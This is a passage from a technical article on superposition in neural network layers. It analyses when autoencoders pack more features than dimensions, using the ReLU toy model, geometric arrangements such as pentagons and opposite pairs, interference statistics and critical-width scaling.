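A bias can also break the tie. If exactly one of three features fires, a network with two dimensions and a bias can drop the third feature and still recover its strength as 1 minus the strengths of the other two. With a bias, the triangle also allows perfect recovery. Two features that share a direction remain indistinguishable, and their total error stays at 1. More generally, when exactly one feature fires, a bias lowers the minimum from n − m to n − m − 1, much as an extra dimension would. Linda and Phil point out that a network without a bias can use one neuron as a constant, so a bias should make little difference in a wide layer.

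### Features that differ or occur together

Few real features are equally common and equally important. A linear autoencoder minimises squared error by keeping the m principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary most. If the features are independent and have different variances, the principal components are the individual features. The autoencoder then minimises squared error by dropping the features with the lowest variance, usually the rarest.

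In one example, there are three independent features, two dimensions and a bias. Two of the features fire on 10% of inputs and the third on 1%. Dropping the rare feature gives an expected squared error of 0.0099. The triangle gives 0.024 even with the best decoder, because some of its error falls on the common features. The triangle is therefore no longer optimal, though it is still far better than dropping a common feature, which gives 0.09.

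Differences in importance have the same effect. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, weighting each feature's squared error at 0.7 times that of the one before. The model learned the five most important features and left out the others. When trained well enough, it reached the same solution regardless of how often features fired. Their ReLU model packed in more features when features were sparse, because the ReLU's threshold can remove small interference.

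If two features have almost the same variance, swapping them or mixing their directions hardly changes the loss. Other influences in training can then easily matter more than the difference in variance.

Correlations between features can favour overlap instead. Prieto and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder on 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle, so neighbouring features tended to occur together. The network learned the data's principal components, which placed all 12 features around a circle when the layer was narrow. No single feature is a principal component here, so a layer that keeps m components represents every feature partially, and the overlap between neighbours helps to reconstruct them. If the data vary along at most m directions, the reconstruction is perfect even when there are more than m features. Packing and dropping therefore give the same error only when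 the inputs have equal variance in every direction, after any bias has removed the average.

### What can decide between tied arrangements

When the inputs vary equally in all directions, rotating the whole space of n features leaves the squared error unchanged. A rotation can gradually turn a network that drops one of three features into one that arranges all three in a triangle, with the same squared error at every step. Squared error therefore does not penalize superposition relative to dropping a feature, and even a weak additional influence can determine where training ends.

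Initialisation is one such influence, because random weights almost never give exactly perpendicular directions or leave a feature with no direction. If squared error doesn't push the weights towards either arrangement, the trained network will usually have overlapping directions too. Linda and Phil warn that this can look like superposition. Overlap in a network trained on squared error is therefore weak evidence that the loss favoured it, and several runs from different starting points are more informative than one. Initialisation can matter even when there is room for every feature. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on layers with at least as many dimensions as features, in which random initial weights led several features to settle on the same neuron. Noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations could then keep them there.

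Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that when this penalty applies to both encoder and decoder, each is the transpose of the other wherever the gradient is zero. The penalty also removes principal components that are too weak relative to its strength. But rotating the feature space does not change the sum of squares, so weight decay alone leaves dropping and the triangle tied. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours dropping the features that do not get a neuron, because for a given sum of squares, the sum of absolute values is smallest when each neuron has a single nonzero weight.

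Noise in the hidden activations can favor either packing or dropping. The loss formula in Shi and colleagues includes a term for this noise, which equals the noise variance times the sum of the squared decoder weights if the noise is the same in every dimension. Suppose that no feature direction may be longer than 1. If a network with m hidden dimensions represents m features and drops the rest, its squared decoder weights must sum to m to reach the minimum noise-free error. If it packs n features as a tight frame of unit directions, the sum is only m²/n. Packing twice as many features as dimensions therefore halves the error from hidden noise. Without the length limit, the network could instead reduce the effect of the noise by making its directions longer.

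Noise in the input had the opposite effect in the experiments that led to the forum post. Linda had trained networks to compute more small circuits than they had hidden neurons, with only one or a few circuits active at a time, and added noise to the inputs to imitate interference from earlier layers. She expected the networks to compromise between using fewer neurons per circuit, which should let less noise through, and using more, which should make circuits easier to tell apart. Instead, they used close to the smallest possible number of neurons per circuit. The post gives no measurements for these runs, but this result would be expected if noise favoured compact circuits and squared error did not counteract it.

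## Squared error with a threshold: only large interference is penalised

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained the best-known small model of superposition on squared error, and it packed in more features than it had dimensions, often in regular geometric patterns. The tie between packing and dropping does not apply here because the model's readout has a threshold that removes small interference, so squared error applies only to what is left. A linear readout passes all interference on to the loss.

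### The small ReLU model

The model has two steps:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions wᵢ, and b holds each feature's bias, the constant that sets its threshold. Elhage and colleagues used the same matrix in both steps to make clear which direction belonged to which feature. In their data, each feature fires with probability p, at a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error summed over features, weighted if some features matter more than others.

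If features fire rarely, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. When feature i fires alone at strength 1, the loss is

(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + (sum over the other features j of ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²).

The first term is zero if the squared length and the bias add up to 1. The second term is the interference. The ReLU removes all negative interference even without a bias. A negative bias also removes positive interference smaller than the bias's magnitude, so only the excess above this threshold enters the loss.

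The ReLU does not reduce the loss from dropping a feature, because a dropped feature's output is constant with or without it. Its threshold does reduce the loss from packing features together, so the two options no longer have equal loss.

### Five features on a pentagon

Five features in two dimensions show both the benefit and the drawback. The figures here come from direct calculation. The five feature directions are 72 degrees apart, and each feature has a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447. When one feature fires at strength 1, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours each have an inner product of 0.447 with it, which the bias cancels exactly. The other two inner products are −1.171, so the ReLU sets those outputs to zero. The readout therefore recovers all five features perfectly when they fire one at a time at full strength.

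By the rank argument, a linear readout without a bias has a total squared error of at least 3 over the same five inputs. For each input, the best such readout of the pentagon estimates the firing feature at 0.4 and gives nonzero values for the four absent ones.

The thresholded pentagon makes its errors on other inputs:

| Active features | Outputs for features 1 to 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
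| 1 at strength 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 at strength 0.5 | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 at strength 0.25 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 and 2 at strength 1 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 at strength 1 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 2.2 |

If two neighbouring features fire, they reinforce each other and both outputs are too high. If features 1 and 3 fire, each pushes the other below the threshold, so neither appears in the output. Feature 2 lies between them and receives interference from both, so its output is positive even though it is absent. This error changes which features appear active, not just how strong they are.

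Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours and five are not, so the pentagon's average error with two active features is 1.3. A network that keeps two features and drops the other three averages 1.2 on the same pairs. With one active feature, that network averages 0.6 and the pentagon averages 0. The pentagon therefore does better only on inputs with a single active feature, and whether its overall error is lower depends on how common those inputs are.

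The threshold also distorts weak activations. A feature that fires alone at strength x has an output of 1.447x − 0.447, or zero if this is negative, so the output is zero below a strength of about 0.31. The gap between x and the output is largest at that point and shrinks to zero at strength 1.

Because the strengths in the 2022 data vary, a pentagon that is exact at strength 1 does not have the lowest loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when one feature fires at a time with a uniformly distributed strength. The optimal pentagon has a squared length of 1.370 and a bias of −0.282. At full strength, the firing feature's output is 1.09 and each neighbour has a false output of 0.14, but features remain detectable down to a strength of 0.21. The formula gives an average squared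 error per input of 0.016, half that of the pentagon that is exact at strength 1. The best threshold lets through some small interference so that less of the weak signals is lost.

### Why the average comes to depend on the tail

In a larger layer, the threshold removes almost all interference on absent features. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and ten of them fire at strength 1. If every direction has length one, typical interference is 0.1. If every direction instead has a squared length of 1.5 and every bias is −0.5, active features still have the right output on average, but typical interference grows to 0.15. An absent feature has a false output only if its interference exceeds 0.5, more than three times the typical size. If interference is normally distributed, this happens to about four of the 9,990 absent features.

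Together, the absent features then add about 0.01 to the expected squared error. The ten active features add about 0.2, because their outputs are well above zero and the ReLU passes their interference through unchanged. In the same layer, the best linear readout leaves an error of about 9, as does dropping 9,000 features.

If typical interference doubles while the threshold stays at 0.5, the squared error on absent features rises about a thousandfold, because many more values exceed the threshold. Without a threshold, it would only quadruple. In this range, squared error after a threshold is about as sensitive to the size of interference as a tenth-power loss without one, which would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

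The equivalence is only local, because once most interference is well above the threshold, the loss again grows roughly with its square. The loss is also still an average, so large errors add almost nothing to it if they are rare enough. Training on this loss can therefore produce a pentagon that fails badly on half of all pairs, if pairs seldom occur.

The bias must also account for interference that is not zero on average. In the theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues on random inputs, each bias is minus half the feature's squared length, minus the average interference from the other features. This puts the threshold halfway between the typical value when the feature is absent and the typical value when it is present.

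One example of thresholding uses an equiangular tight frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions. The worst-case guarantee for this frame covers at most three active features, but in the example six fire at strength 1, and a threshold of 6/7 still separates them from the 44 absent ones.

### Pairs, polygons and points on a sphere

The idea that superposition has a characteristic geometry comes largely from the 2022 experiments. In the first, a model had two dimensions in which to represent five features of different importance. When all features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With p = 0.2, it arranged four features in two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. With p = 0.1, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

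To study equal features, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many values of p. They divided the number of dimensions by the sum of the features' squared lengths, which gives roughly the number of dimensions per represented feature. This number fell as features became rarer, but it stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of p, where the features formed opposite pairs, each sharing one dimension.

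Geometry may explain why the number stayed there. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all have overlaps of zero or less with one another, and m perpendicular opposite pairs reach this limit. With up to two features per dimension, the ReLU alone can therefore remove all interference when one feature fires, and the readout recovers that feature exactly at any strength. With more features, some overlaps must be positive, and removing the interference requires a negative bias, which weakens or erases small signals.

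Elhage and colleagues also measured the share of a dimension that each feature occupied. The values clustered at a few fractions, each of which matched a shape:

| Share of a dimension | Shape | Features and dimensions | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | no |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 in 2 | no |
| 1/2 | opposite pair | 2 in 1 | no |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 in 2 | yes |
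| 3/8 | square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 in 3 | yes |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The resemblance comes from the loss formula. If the represented features all have length one and no bias, and one fires at strength 1, the first term of the loss is fixed and the rest is the sum of ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ)² over all pairs. Minimising this sum means arranging points on a sphere that, unlike electrons, repel each other only when they are less than 90 degrees apart.

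In a space with many dimensions, the features usually split into small groups in perpendicular subspaces. For example, the Thomson solution for five points in three dimensions is a triangle with one point above it and one below. In the 2022 models, some features had shares of 2/3 and others 1/2, instead of a common share of 3/5, which fits a triangle and a separate opposite pair. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this separation helps because features in different groups cannot interfere, which makes large total interference less likely.

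The shapes changed when features were unequal or related. When one feature of a pentagon fired less often than the others, its neighbours moved closer to it. When it became rare enough, the pentagon was replaced by two pairs of opposite features, and the rare feature was no longer represented. Features that never fired together tended to take opposite directions. Features that always fired together became perpendicular if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side.

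Elhage and colleagues cautioned that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly peculiar to their model. Gradient descent also did not easily move from one shape to another in two dimensions, so they trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

### Which of the shapes hold up

The best explanation of the shapes so far is that they are tight frames. Ivanov and colleagues' theorem about models whose features use the layer's full capacity covers all the shapes in the table. It determines a shape uniquely only if the group has one more feature than dimensions, as pairs, triangles and tetrahedra do. When a group has more features than that, many different arrangements are tight frames, so full use of capacity does not explain why a model would learn a regular one.

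Training also doesn't always find the shape with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues remarked that their models would not arrange six independent features in a hexagon. Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated the loss for six features in two dimensions when only one fires at a time. A hexagon has a loss of 0.048, while a pentagon with the sixth feature dropped has a loss of at least 0.062. But in their training runs, which often started near a square, models moved from four features to five but never from five to six.

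The same team also sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights given the training data. In those samples, the hexagon did replace the pentagon as the most common shape, at between 600 and 700 training examples. The missing hexagons therefore result from how gradient descent explores the weights, at least when features are very rare. They are not evidence that squared error favours pentagons.

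Opposite pairs also appear under other conditions. Prieto and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder and a ReLU autoencoder on the same 12 features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model placed the features around a circle, much as the linear model did. With six or more, it placed them in opposite pairs. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can all avoid positive overlaps, so the change happened where the ReLU could first remove all interference between single features.

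The evidence for neat shapes is weaker when many rare features share a layer. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a replication with 160 features, 20 dimensions and p = 0.01. Each feature occupied about 0.08 of a dimension, so a rule that counted features with shares below 0.1 as dropped would have discarded all 160. But their mean squared length was 1.40 and the reconstruction loss was low, so the model had represented them, though diffusely, without clear pairs or dedicated dimensions. Their shares add up to only about 13 of the 20 dimensions, so they did not form a tight frame either. In the 3,200 runs by Ivanov and colleagues, the shares came much closer to the maximum.

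*The Persian Rug* (2024) studies a large version of the model in which the readout has its own weights instead of reusing the encoder's. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues' summary, every feature affects its own output with the same strength, and the interference between features is small and averages zero. The biases are all slightly negative and nearly equal. These properties would fit random directions about as well as a highly regular arrangement.

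The shapes also depend on the objective. Shi and colleagues note that a model with a quadratic objective, which Scherlis and colleagues studied in 2022, favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms several small shapes. The mechanism from 2022, in which a threshold makes it worthwhile to pack features together, has therefore held up best, while the list of polygons and polyhedra applies to a narrower set of models.

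### A theorem for power activations

A ReLU is hard to analyse because it treats positive and negative values differently. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner left out the bias and replaced the ReLU with a power function, which raises each inner product to an odd power r. This works as a soft threshold. Cubing, for example, leaves 1 unchanged but shrinks 0.1 to 0.001.

If one feature fires at strength 1 and all directions have length one, then with an activation of power r, the output for an absent feature is its overlap with the active feature raised to the power r. The squared error is therefore that overlap to the power 2r. With a cubic activation, squared error penalises the sixth power of overlaps, just as a loss exponent of 6 does with a linear readout.

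The theorem covers higher powers. For a linear activation, the gain over always outputting zero was at most a constant times pm, where the constant depends only on r and the distribution of strengths.

- Without superposition, the gain is still of order pm, whatever the power.
- With superposition, it can be of order pmʳ, and no more. The proof requires m to be large enough and n to exceed mʳ, and it shows that weights with this gain exist when p is at most about 1/mʳ.

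With 10 dimensions and a cubic activation, the gain could grow in proportion to 1,000 features instead of 10, ignoring constants. The data would have to be very sparse, with p at most about 0.001, which means that on average at most about one of the 1,000 features would fire at a time.

The upper limit comes from a version of the rank argument. The cube of an inner product is a weighted sum of products of three activations, and m activations have m³ such products. A cubic readout is therefore a linear readout of m³ numbers, each of which can contribute a gain of at most order p.

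To show that this limit is achievable, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner needed mʳ directions whose largest overlap was at most a constant divided by √m. A low average overlap would not have been enough for their proof. The largest overlap among random directions exceeds this bound by a factor of about √(log m), so they constructed suitable directions using finite field theory.

When features fire more often, the theorem no longer determines the gain. The construction guarantees a gain of order m·p^(1/r), while the best general upper bound is of order m and requires an extra assumption about the distribution of strengths. Numerical optimisation with 6,000 features, a cubic activation and 10 or 15 dimensions agreed with the theorem for rare features but was inconclusive for more frequent ones.

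The result does not explain the shapes in the ReLU model. An odd power keeps the sign of its input, so an overlap of −1 causes as large an error as an overlap of 1, and opposite pairs have no advantage. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that gradient descent would find directions as structured as the ones in their proof, and they leave open what it would find instead.

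## How often features fire decides whether packing pays

A threshold can remove the interference that a single active feature causes, but it cannot separate two active features whose signals have cancelled. How much this matters depends on how often features fire together. If each feature fires independently with probability p, each pair fires together with probability p². Halving p therefore halves the error from dropping a feature but cuts the error from collisions to a quarter.

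### One feature too many

The simplest case has m dimensions and m + 1 features. Guo and colleagues compare two arrangements. In one, m features have perpendicular directions and the network drops the last. In the other, the last feature shares a dimension with one of the others and points in the opposite direction. When only one feature in this pair fires, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly, so the pair causes errors only when both fire.

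If both features fire at strength 1, they cancel, so both outputs are zero and the squared error is 2. Packing therefore adds an average error of 2p². It removes the error of p − p² that comes from dropping the feature and always outputting the best constant, so packing is better whenever p is below 1/3. If strengths vary uniformly between zero and some maximum, cancellation causes less error and the limit rises to 4/7. These limits come from direct calculation. Guo and colleagues compared only the orders of magnitude, p and p², to conclude that some superposition always beats none when features are rare and independent.

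The same counting roughly explains what Elhage and colleagues saw with five features in two dimensions, where the arrangement changed from opposite pairs to a pentagon somewhere between p = 0.2 and p = 0.1. The table gives the average squared error, again calculated directly, when features fire at strength 1.

| Features firing | Two kept, three dropped | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
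|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

For small p, exactly one of the five features fires on a fraction of about 5p of inputs, and exactly two fire on about 10p². Compared with the opposite pairs, the pentagon lowers the loss by 0.2 × 5p = p on the one-feature inputs and raises it by 0.5 × 10p² = 5p² on the two-feature inputs. With only these terms, the two arrangements tie at p = 0.2. The tie moves to about 0.13 if we also count inputs with more active features and give the dropped feature its best constant output. The 2022 features varied in strength and importance, so the close agreement is partly luck.

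Elhage and colleagues write the loss as a sum with one term for each possible number of active features. As p falls, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate, and the term for zero penalises only positive biases.

### Interference from one feature and from two

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) names these two situations. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two overlapping features is present, and the readout has to distinguish which one. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present, and the readout has to represent two features at normal strength instead of, for example, one at double strength.

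The benefit of representing a feature and the rate of alternating interference are both proportional to p, so their ratio stays the same as features become rarer. The rate of simultaneous interference is proportional to p², so it becomes negligible by comparison. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the harm from simultaneous interference is the main factor in whether a model uses superposition.

The inference depends on a readout that can handle alternating interference, which a linear readout can't. If a linear readout reads an opposite pair at full strength, it estimates the absent feature at −1 whenever the other fires, and these errors are as frequent as the omissions they replace. This is why sparsity did not favour packing in the linear models. Packing lowers the loss when a threshold removes most of the alternating interference and sparsity removes most of the simultaneous interference.

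The type of feature matters too. If a feature's strength varies continuously, the readout can fail to distinguish a weak activation of it from a strong activation of an overlapping feature. Gurnee and colleagues argue that binary features, which are either present or absent, tolerate more overlap. They note that the 2022 models tended to pack at most five continuous features into two dimensions, while a later study packed in many more binary ones. As they acknowledge, the binary features in that study also never fired together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feature type.

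Features that exclude each other never cause interference at the same time. For example, the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" can't occupy the same position in a text. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of neurons in the early layers of language models detected such phrases, and that each of these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Given this argument, one would expect superposition here, but the researchers did not test whether mutual exclusion was the cause.

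### Few active features give interference a heavy tail

Sparsity also changes the shape of the distribution of interference. The calculation here, which does not come from a published source, uses kurtosis. For a quantity with mean zero, kurtosis is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is the amount above 3. High kurtosis means that rare, large values account for much of the variation.

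Suppose that all overlaps have the same size c and random signs, and that n features fire independently with probability p at strength 1. Each feature then contributes c or −c to the interference with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The mean square of this contribution is pc² and its mean fourth power is pc⁴, so its kurtosis is 1/p. This is a case of a rule in Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*: making a variable nonzero only with probability p divides its kurtosis by p. When n independent contributions of this kind add up, the excess kurtosis of the sum is that of one contribution divided by n:

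excess kurtosis of interference = (1/p − 3)/n = 1/k − 3/n ≈ 1/k.

| Expected number firing, k | Inputs with no interference | One overlap, relative to root-mean-square interference | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 3.2 | 13 |
| 1 | 47% | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.14 | 3.02 |

When 50 features are active, interference is almost normally distributed. When an average of 0.1 features are active (k = 0.1), interference is zero on 91% of inputs and at least three times its root-mean-square size on the rest.

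Unequal overlaps make the tail heavier. Random directions, for example, give an excess kurtosis of about 3/k. Variation in the number of active features also makes the tail heavier. If exactly k features fired on every input, overlaps of equal size would give an excess kurtosis of −2/k, and the tail would be slightly lighter than a normal distribution's.

Squared error with a linear readout depends only on the mean square, so none of this affects it. The fourth power of the error does depend on the tail, but omission error has a heavier tail than interference. A dropped feature causes an error of 1 on a fraction p of inputs and none otherwise, which gives a kurtosis of about 1/p, or n/k. Interference has a kurtosis of 3 + 1/k. If the two kinds of error have the same mean square, the mean fourth power of omission error is therefore n/(3k + 1) times that of interference. With 10,000 features,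 this factor is 66 at k = 50 and 2,500 at k = 1. Raising the loss exponent above 2 thus shifts the comparison towards packing, most strongly when the data is sparse.

A higher exponent can make sparsity matter even to a linear readout. Suppose a model packs 10,000 features into 1,000 dimensions along random directions and reads each at full strength. Under squared error, packing has about 11 times the loss of dropping 9,000 features, however rare the features are. The best linear readout would roughly close that gap. Under the fourth power, packing has the lower loss if fewer than about 29 features fire at once and the output for dropped features is always zero. The limit is about 20 if that output is the best constant. A readout that shrank its estimates could raise both limits.

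### How much of a dimension each feature receives

The comparison so far has been between dropping a feature and packing it in, but a network can also give features unequal amounts of room. Scherlis and colleagues measure this room by a feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it receives:

capacity of feature i = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / (sum over all features j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²).

This is Elhage and colleagues' measure of a feature's share of a dimension, written for directions of any length. It is 0 for a dropped feature and 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself.

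Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited resource divided among features, with a total of at most m. At the minimum of the loss, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fractional share, since otherwise moving some from one to another would lower the loss. Sharing is stable if each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If each addition helps more, it is better to give some features a whole dimension and drop the rest.

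They worked this out exactly for a small network in which m neurons square their inputs and the output is the sum of the results plus a constant. The target is the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over all features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

(κ − 1) × (sum over i of (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)²) + 2 × (sum over i ≠ j of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²),

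where κ is the kurtosis of each input feature, not of the interference. The first part is the error in the features' own contributions. The second is interference from products xᵢxⱼ, which do not belong in the target and are nonzero only when both features fire.

If a feature is equally likely to be positive or negative and always fires at the same absolute strength, κ is 1/p. Sparsity therefore increases the weight on representing features correctly relative to the weight on interference. This is the earlier comparison of p with p², with both sides divided by p² because the variance is fixed at 1.

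When κ is 3 or less, sharing never lowers the loss, and the m most important features can each take a whole dimension. At exactly 3, if the features are equally important, every allocation that uses all the capacity gives the same loss. Above 3, features with importance between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ each get a fraction of a dimension, while less important features get nothing and more important ones get a full dimension. The cut-off λ depends on the number of dimensions available. For features that always fire with the same absolute strength, sharing starts when p falls below 1/3. At p = 0.01, such features can share even if their importances differ by a factor of almost 50.

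Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with six features and three different activation functions. In their own model, with all three functions, features at low kurtosis switched abruptly from being dropped to getting a whole dimension, while at high kurtosis they came to share dimensions gradually. The 2022 model also moved towards sharing as kurtosis rose, but in a large region a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, as it does in an opposite pair. The effect of sparsity is therefore more consistent across these models than the exact division of capacity. All of these models used squared error.

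### From two groups of features to one

Guo and colleagues looked for the same change in much larger versions of the small ReLU model, which they trained with 10,000 equally important features at many widths. In the main experiments, all features fired independently and equally often, with strengths spread uniformly between 0 and 2. Each feature's vector started in a random direction with length one, and each of the 30,000 training steps used new inputs.

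In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with direction lengths of around 1 and the other with lengths that had shrunk almost to zero. The biases also formed two groups. Training had dropped features that started out with a full-length direction, although nothing in the data distinguished them from the features it kept. In wider layers the dropped group was smaller, and above a critical width all features formed a single group with nearly equal lengths. With k = 50, this happened at widths of 350 and above.

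The change from two groups to one is a continuous phase transition, because the fraction of features represented rises smoothly until it reaches 1. Even the narrow layers represented more features than they had dimensions. The number of represented features per dimension was highest near the transition.

| | Well below the critical width | Well above the critical width |
|---|---|---|
| Features represented | some | all |
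| Main source of loss | omission | interference |
| Effect of more active features | loss grows in proportion to k | loss grows roughly as k² |
| Effect of more dimensions | loss falls slowly | loss falls roughly as 1/m |

The critical width grows as k log(n/k), so it depends mainly on k, the number of features that fire at once, and only weakly on n, the number that exist.

Experiments on rare features can mislead if training stops too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a first run with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own dimension. About 8% of the features still appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and 82% at p = 0.01. Rare features occur in few training batches, so they take longer to learn, and the fixed number of training steps was too small for them. Guo and colleagues' results did not change when they extended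 training to 50,000 steps, and ten random starting points gave almost identical losses, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the transition they found.

Counting information gives a lower limit on the width. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how far an ideal code could compress sparse features. If each number carries H bits, the code needs

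p + (1/H) × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

dimensions per feature. The first term pays for the strengths of the active features and the second for identifying which features are active. For H of 16 or 32 bits, the total is close to p unless features are extremely rare, and it followed the 2022 measurements of dimensions per feature fairly well, except where opposite pairs persisted. With 10,000 features, k = 50 and 16 bits, the formula gives 78 dimensions. This is well below the width at which the ReLU networks represented everything, as one would expect, since an ideal code can use a far more elaborate decoder than a single threshold.

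### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm in k log(n/k) comes from the height of the threshold. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues assume that the represented features have the lowest mean squared overlap the Welch bound allows, and that interference is normally distributed. With strengths between 0 and 2, the mean squared strength is 4/3. If the layer represents all n features and n is much larger than m, the variance of the interference is σ² = 4k/(3m).

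Let the threshold be β times σ. An absent feature has a false output only if its interference exceeds the threshold, and the resulting squared error falls roughly as e^(−β²/2). Raising the threshold is costly for active features, because it lowers their outputs too. Longer directions can make up for this on average, but they cannot correct weak and strong activations at the same time. For these strengths, the remaining error per active feature is β²σ²/4, plus σ² from the interference itself. The loss per feature is therefore about

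σ² × [T(β) + p(β²/4 + 1)],

where T(β) is the squared error that gets past the threshold on absent features, in units of σ². Absent features outnumber active ones by about 1/p to 1, so the threshold must be high enough to make T(β) about as small as p. Setting e^(−β²/2) equal to p gives

β = √(2 log(1/p)) = √(2 log(n/k)).

At this threshold, most of the loss comes from distortion in the strengths of active features, which contributes approximately 2k² log(n/k)/(3nm) per feature. Dropping a feature adds a loss of 4k/(3n). The two are equal at m = (k/2) log(n/k), but the critical width is twice this, k log(n/k), because every feature added to the layer also increases interference for all the others. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, the critical width is 265 dimensions, reasonably close to the width found in trained networks.

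The tail of a normal distribution falls so fast that a modest increase in the threshold removes most false outputs. If the tail fell only exponentially, β would have to grow as log(n/k) instead of its square root to keep the same balance, and the critical width would grow as k times the square of that logarithm.

The formula is less reliable for layers of ordinary size. At p = 0.005, minimising the expression for the loss numerically gives β ≈ 2.4, while the formula gives 3.3. The formula also gets the effect of varying firing strengths wrong. Its general version predicts a critical width that shrinks to zero when all features fire at the same strength, but the trained networks needed more dimensions as strengths became more equal. Guo and colleagues' full numerical calculation reproduces the trend seen in the trained networks.

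Other results support the dependence on k and n. *The Persian Rug* derives a threshold of the same order for a readout with its own weights, and finds that the loss changes from order p in narrow layers to order p²n/m, up to logarithms, in wider ones. It also shows that no other activation function applied to each output separately can reduce the loss below p²n/m by more than logarithmic factors, because noise in the strengths of active features remains. The guarantee Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for random inputs scales nearly the same way, with up to order m/log n active features. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has long had the same k log(n/k) scaling.

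### Unequal frequencies and crowded inputs

Real features do not all fire equally often. Guo and colleagues also trained networks in which firing probability fell with a feature's rank as a power law, with k fixed. As frequencies became more unequal, the critical width rose and the loss fell. The networks were more likely to represent common features, so the rarest ones were represented last and delayed full representation. Common features also had more room, with higher leverage, shorter directions and thresholds closer to zero, because they needed less protection from interference.

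A simple perturbation calculation predicted the direction of these changes but overestimated their size. It assumes that frequencies differ only slightly, whereas the most common feature in the test fired about five times as often as average. When frequencies followed much steeper power laws, the features no longer split into two groups, and their lengths varied continuously from common features to rare ones. A real layer may therefore have no clear boundary between represented and dropped features.

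Elhage and colleagues trained a model that arranged five features in a pentagon. The model dropped one feature once it fired about 2.5 times less often than the other four. Its lower firing rate had reduced the benefit of keeping it, but not the interference among the other four.

Two datasets with the same average number of active features can need different widths, because the spread in that number also matters. Guo and colleagues kept the average, k, at 20 and varied the spread by making features more or less likely to fire together. A larger spread raised the critical width. Above that width, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the variance of the number of active features, while well below it the loss hardly changed. For random directions and features of strength 1, the excess kurtosis of interference also grows with this variance. It is three times the variance divided by k², so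 at k = 20 it is 0.15 for independent features and 1.5 at the largest variance in the experiments.

### How training changes the tail

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation overestimates the part of the tail that gets past the threshold. To measure the difference, they trained networks whose directions could move freely but had to have equal lengths. The mean squared overlap reached the Welch floor, so training could not reduce the variance of interference any further and instead changed the shape of its distribution. Large positive interference, which causes false outputs, became rarer than in a normal distribution, while the negative tail, which the ReLU removes, became longer.

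As a result, the trained networks had a slightly lower loss than the theory predicted. When Guo and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one reconstructed from the trained overlaps, the prediction matched. This is direct evidence that squared error after a threshold shapes the tail even when the average is already at its minimum. The effect faded as m became small relative to n, which suggests that training can do little to rearrange the overlaps in very crowded layers.

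The theory also assumes that many features fire at once. *The Persian Rug* likewise relies on normally distributed interference, in a limit where n grows while p stays fixed, so k grows too. Neither approximation covers inputs with only one or two active features, where the kurtosis calculation gives the heaviest tails. The pentagons and opposite pairs in the smallest models occur with so few active features.

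Evidence from language models is indirect so far. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a larger language model. Below a critical width of the same form, the loss reached a floor that they attribute to dropped features. Other work found that loss in openly available language models fell in inverse proportion to width, as it does in the small model above the transition.

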